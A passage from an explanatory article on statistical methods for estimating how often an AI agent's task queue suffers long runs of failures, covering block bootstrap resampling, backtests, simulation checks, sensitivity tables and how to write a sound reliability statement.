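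The width of the interval depends heavily on which piece the analyst resamples. In the version of the queue where all 20,000 monthly failures come in 20 outages of 1,000, drawing single tasks makes the number of failures vary by about 140, or 0.7%, from one resample to the next. But the real number of failures depends on the number of outages, which varies by about 4.5, or 22%, if outages follow a Poisson process. The interval is therefore about 32 times too narrow. Drawing single failures makes the same mistake, because it treats 1,000 failures with one cause as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

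The *block bootstrap* resamples whole stretches of time, so failures that happened together stay together. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) credits the method to Hall (1985) and Künsch (1989). For the queue, the analyst could resample days. It is best to extract the runs first and then resample each day with the runs that began on it, because cutting the log at midnight and rejoining the pieces would split some runs and create others.

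*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how badly a confidence interval can mislead when it treats related results as independent. The data were a small language model's answers to school maths problems, many of them variants of the same template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the interval was just as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time, because the scores varied more than three times as much. Computing the interval by resampling whole templates raised that figure to 85%.

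Resampling did not work fully with ten templates, and it worked less well with fewer groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from only two software repositories and resampled whole repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because there was "nothing to resample". Qiu got close to 95% by using earlier results to estimate how much repositories differ and widening the usual interval to match. An operator with few bad days could use results from an earlier version of the agent in the same way, provided the two versions fail in similar patterns.

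The correction is often smaller than this. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of language models' research ideas, got intervals 11% to 27% wider by resampling whole groups of related comparisons. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) got intervals about 1.5 times as wide. How much wider the intervals should be depends on how alike the members of a group are, which an analyst can't know without trying the correction.

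### How long a block, and how many

A block should last longer than the dependence between failures. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) says that the best length for estimating a variance grows with the cube root of the number of observations, but this rule doesn't give the length itself. Using the cube root of 12 million as the length, for example, would give blocks of 229 tasks, which the queue handles in ten minutes. Those blocks would be too short if bad periods last for hours.

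Longer blocks help, but they may not be enough when dependence is strong. *Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence* (2026) reports simulations of one series of 3,000 values in which dependence lasted 11 steps. Intervals contained the true value 91.8% of the time with blocks of 15 values and 93.8% with blocks of 60. For another series, in which each value retained 80% of the previous one, the figure was only 91.0% even with the longest blocks.

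Longer blocks also mean fewer blocks per log. A block should hold at least one full cycle of easy and hard work, so if hard periods come once per 200,000 tasks on average, a month's log has five blocks and a year's has 60. *Patterns in Spatio-Temporal Extremes* (2022) used blocks of 1,000 on a series of 12,000 values, which is only 12 blocks' worth of data, and noted that even a series this long contained very few long clusters.

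Resampling is a bad way to put an interval on how often severe runs occur when the log has only one or two. If a year's log had two severe runs on different days, 13% of resamples of those 365 days would contain neither. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar problem when it resampled 20 test items to study a rare kind of harmful answer. The outcome hardly varied in some resamples, which made the error estimates unstable, and a p-value of 0.025 became 0.18. The exact Poisson interval is safer when there are only a few runs.

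An analyst can also resample whole clusters. The earlier 210-day log had 12 severe days in clusters of 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2. Treating the days as independent gives their rate a standard error of 29%, and treating the clusters as independent gives 49%. But a resample that always draws five clusters gives only 19%, because it ignores that the period could have had three clusters or eight. The analyst has to vary the number of clusters too, for instance by drawing it from a Poisson distribution with a mean of five.

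Drees (2015), in *Bootstrapping Empirical Processes of Cluster Functionals with Application to Extremograms*, gave each block a random weight instead of drawing blocks, and found that this compared well with an established method that draws blocks of random length. Whichever method an analyst uses, failures should cluster as much in the resampled logs as in the original. *Modeling spatial processes with unknown extremal dependence class* (2017) checked the clustering by comparing the extremal index before and after resampling. For runs of failures, an analyst can instead compare the number of runs of each length.

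Suppose the queue's days differ somewhat, and resampling whole days doubles the standard error of the return period from 3% to 6%. Combining this with the error in the audit gives an interval of 2.1 to 6.2 months, hardly wider than the interval from the audit error alone.

### Comparing runs of every length

The fitted model predicts how many runs of each length the log should contain, and the analyst can check all these predictions at once. The table compares the queue's log with two models. Both models have a 2% failure rate, a 30% repeat probability and a 90% recording probability. In the alternative model, hard periods cover 1.75% of the work, and tasks fail 58% of the time during them and 1% of the time otherwise.

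| Length of run | In the year's log | Markov chain | Hard periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 42,610 | 42,574 | 28,367 |
| 3 or more | 11,480 | 11,495 | 14,322 |
| 4 or more | 3,071 | 3,104 | 7,472 |
| 6 or more | 241 | 226 | 2,036 |
| 8 or more | 19 | 16 | 555 |
| 10 or more | 2 | 1.2 | 151 |

At every run length, the Markov chain fits and the alternative is badly wrong. An analyst could not have distinguished the two using only the failure rate and the repeat probability, yet under the hard-period model a run of ten happens about once a day.

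The longest run alone would be a weak test, as it is when failures are independent, because its length barely changes when long runs become several times as common.

A good fit doesn't confirm the recording probability, since the Markov chain would fit this log equally well at 85% or 95%.

### Fitting on early data and counting later runs

A *backtest* uses the early part of a record to predict the later part. The analyst fits the model to the first six months of the log and counts the severe runs in the last six. That count must be compared with the predicted number of logged runs, 0.6. The corrected rate predicts 1.7 actual runs, including those missing from the log, so comparing 1.7 with the count would make a correct estimate look too high.

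Backtests of rare events have little power. Suppose the analyst rejects the estimate if the last six months contain three or more logged runs. A correct estimate would fail this test 2.3% of the time. If severe runs were really twice as common as predicted, the expected number would be 1.2, and the chance of seeing three or more would be

$$1 - e^{-1.2}\left(1 + 1.2 + \frac{1.2^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.12 .$$

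An estimate that is half the true rate passes the test 88% of the time, and one that is a fifth of the true rate passes 42% of the time. No result could show that the estimate is too high, because even if it is correct, there is a 55% chance that no runs will be logged. To have an 80% chance of catching an estimate that is half the true rate, the test would have to last seven and a half years, long enough for about nine expected runs.

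Banks have the same problem even though they have more data. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* considers a bank that forecasts a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts the exceptions, the days when it exceeds that loss, over 250 days. If supervisors reject any model with five or more exceptions, they reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose true rate is 2%, assuming that exceptions are independent. Because no single cut-off works well, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to supply more information about its model.

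A backtest is more informative if the operator counts shorter runs. The last six months should contain about 113 logged runs of six or more failures, give or take 11, so a doubling of that number would be obvious. This tests the model only up to runs of about six, but it is much better than a test that nearly every estimate passes.

Researchers who generate their own data can backtest many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* divided 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance into as many separate test and deployment sets as possible. Across all the settings tried, 72% of its forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by several orders of magnitude. Most operators will have only one backtest, and a method that sometimes misses this badly could easily pass it.

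The two parts of a backtest must also be separate. Qiu first split the maths problems by difficulty, and found that most of the original questions behind the early data also had another version in the test data. In an incident log, an outage that spans the split date similarly puts related failures in both parts, so the analyst should move the split to a quiet period.

### Simulating logs with a known answer

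The true recurrence rate of a real queue is unknown, so an analyst can test the method on simulated queues with a chosen rate. The simulation should include reporting faults as well as failures. The analyst applies the whole method, including the audit, to each simulated log and compares the estimate with the chosen rate.

Here are the expected results when the true return period is 3.6 months and the log loses 10% of failures in one of three ways. In each case, the audit finds a recording probability of about 90%, and the analyst divides by 0.9 as before.

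| Fault in the simulated log | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| Scattered failures appear as successes | 3.6 months |
| Scattered failures leave no row, so their neighbours become consecutive | 2.8 months |
| Whole runs appear as successes | 1.5 months |

The method gives the correct estimate only when the log misses failures in the way the correction assumes. When whole runs are missing, the logged repeat probability of 30% is already correct, and the correction raises it to 33%. The 95% interval would almost never contain 3.6 months.

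Collecting more data would not correct a constant bias. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) shows that when a method has such a bias, its intervals contain the true value less often as the sample grows, because they narrow around the wrong value.

Checking an interval requires many simulated logs. *Inference procedures in sequential trial emulation with survival outcomes* (2024) calculates that measuring a 95% success rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points takes 211 simulated data sets. With 20, the standard error would be nearly five percentage points.

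A test is also too easy if it simulates data from the same model it then fits. Belzile and colleagues tested extreme-value software on samples from a gamma distribution, which the generalised Pareto distribution only approximates above a high threshold. An analyst could likewise simulate a queue with hard periods or outages and measure the error in the Markov estimate.

### Which assumption matters most

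A *sensitivity table* shows how the answer changes when the analyst changes one assumption at a time. The queue's estimate is 3.6 months, and the alternatives are:

| Changed assumption | Return period | Evidence that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording probability is 85% | 2.1 months | A larger audit |
| Recording probability is 95% | 6.1 months | A larger audit |
| The log misses whole runs, not scattered failures | 9.0 months | An audit of unbroken stretches |
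| Repeat probability rises to 40% after the eighth failure | 2.0 months | Many more years of data |
| Hard periods cause the repeats | About a day | The year's log, which already does |
| Failures are independent | 8.3 billion years | The year's log, which already does |

The choice of dependence model affects the estimate by far the most, but the operator can settle most of that question from the log. Among the questions that remain open, the estimate depends most on which failures the log misses. Investigating this takes little effort, so the operator should do it before publishing anything.

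A rise in the repeat probability after the eighth failure is harder to detect. It would increase the expected number of logged runs of nine or more from 4.5 a year to about 6, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Two assumptions can also be wrong together. If the repeat probability rises in this way and the recording probability is 85%, the return period is about five weeks.

With extreme-value methods, the table also needs a row for each plausible shape of the tail.

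### A poor statement and a sound one

Suppose the operator reports that its agent succeeds on 98.2% of tasks and fails ten times in a row once every ten months. Both figures come directly from the log, but a reader can't judge either of them.

| What a reader needs | What the announcement leaves open |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | Whether a wrong answer counts, or only an error code |
| Run rule | Whether one lucky success ends a run, and whose tasks are in the sequence |
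| Exposure | How many tasks the log covers, and how many the agent handles in ten months |
| Version | Whether the agent in the log is the one now in use |
| Recording probability | Whether anyone checked for missed failures |
| Dependence model | How the operator got from single failures to runs |
| Interval | Whether ten months could be two |
| Most important assumption | What would change the answer most if it were wrong |

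The tasks counted as exposure in the denominator have to be the same kind as those in which failures are counted. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses a comparison of Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and notes that the comparison's validity depends on where and under what conditions both groups drove. An operator who counted severe runs only among refund requests but divided by all requests would make the agent look safer than it is.

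A sound statement of the same evidence would be:

> A task fails if the customer receives a wrong answer or none. A severe run is ten or more failures in the queue with no success between them. Version 4 of the agent handled 12 million tasks from January to December. We estimate one severe run per 3.6 million tasks, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.2 million. At a million tasks a month, the chance of a severe run in any month is about 24%. The log shows two severe runs, but an audit of 7,000 tasks found that it contains about 90% of failures, and we have corrected for the missing ones. We assume that after any failure, the next task has a 30% chance of failing, however long the run already is. Logged runs of up to about eight failures fit this pattern. Our most important assumption is that the missing failures are scattered. If whole runs are missing, the estimate becomes one severe run per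 9 million tasks. These figures apply until we change the model, its instructions or its tools.

The 95% interval accounts for random error in the log and the audit, but not for the chance that the correction is the wrong kind. The statement therefore gives the figure of 9 million separately, since it lies well outside the interval.

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, which they call a *reliability case*, before giving an AI system more autonomy. Its headings cover the intended function, operating conditions, failure definition, metrics, evidence, monitoring and limits. A statement about runs also needs to include the run rule and the recording probability, since each can change the estimate several-fold.

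They also connect each result to a decision. Waymo's disengagement rate showed no clear improvement, so they conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. The queue's operator can use the interval in the same way. If hiring a standby support team pays off whenever severe runs come more often than once in ten months, every return period still plausible in the sensitivity table leads to the same decision. If it pays off only when they come more often than once in four months, the operator should pay for a larger audit first.
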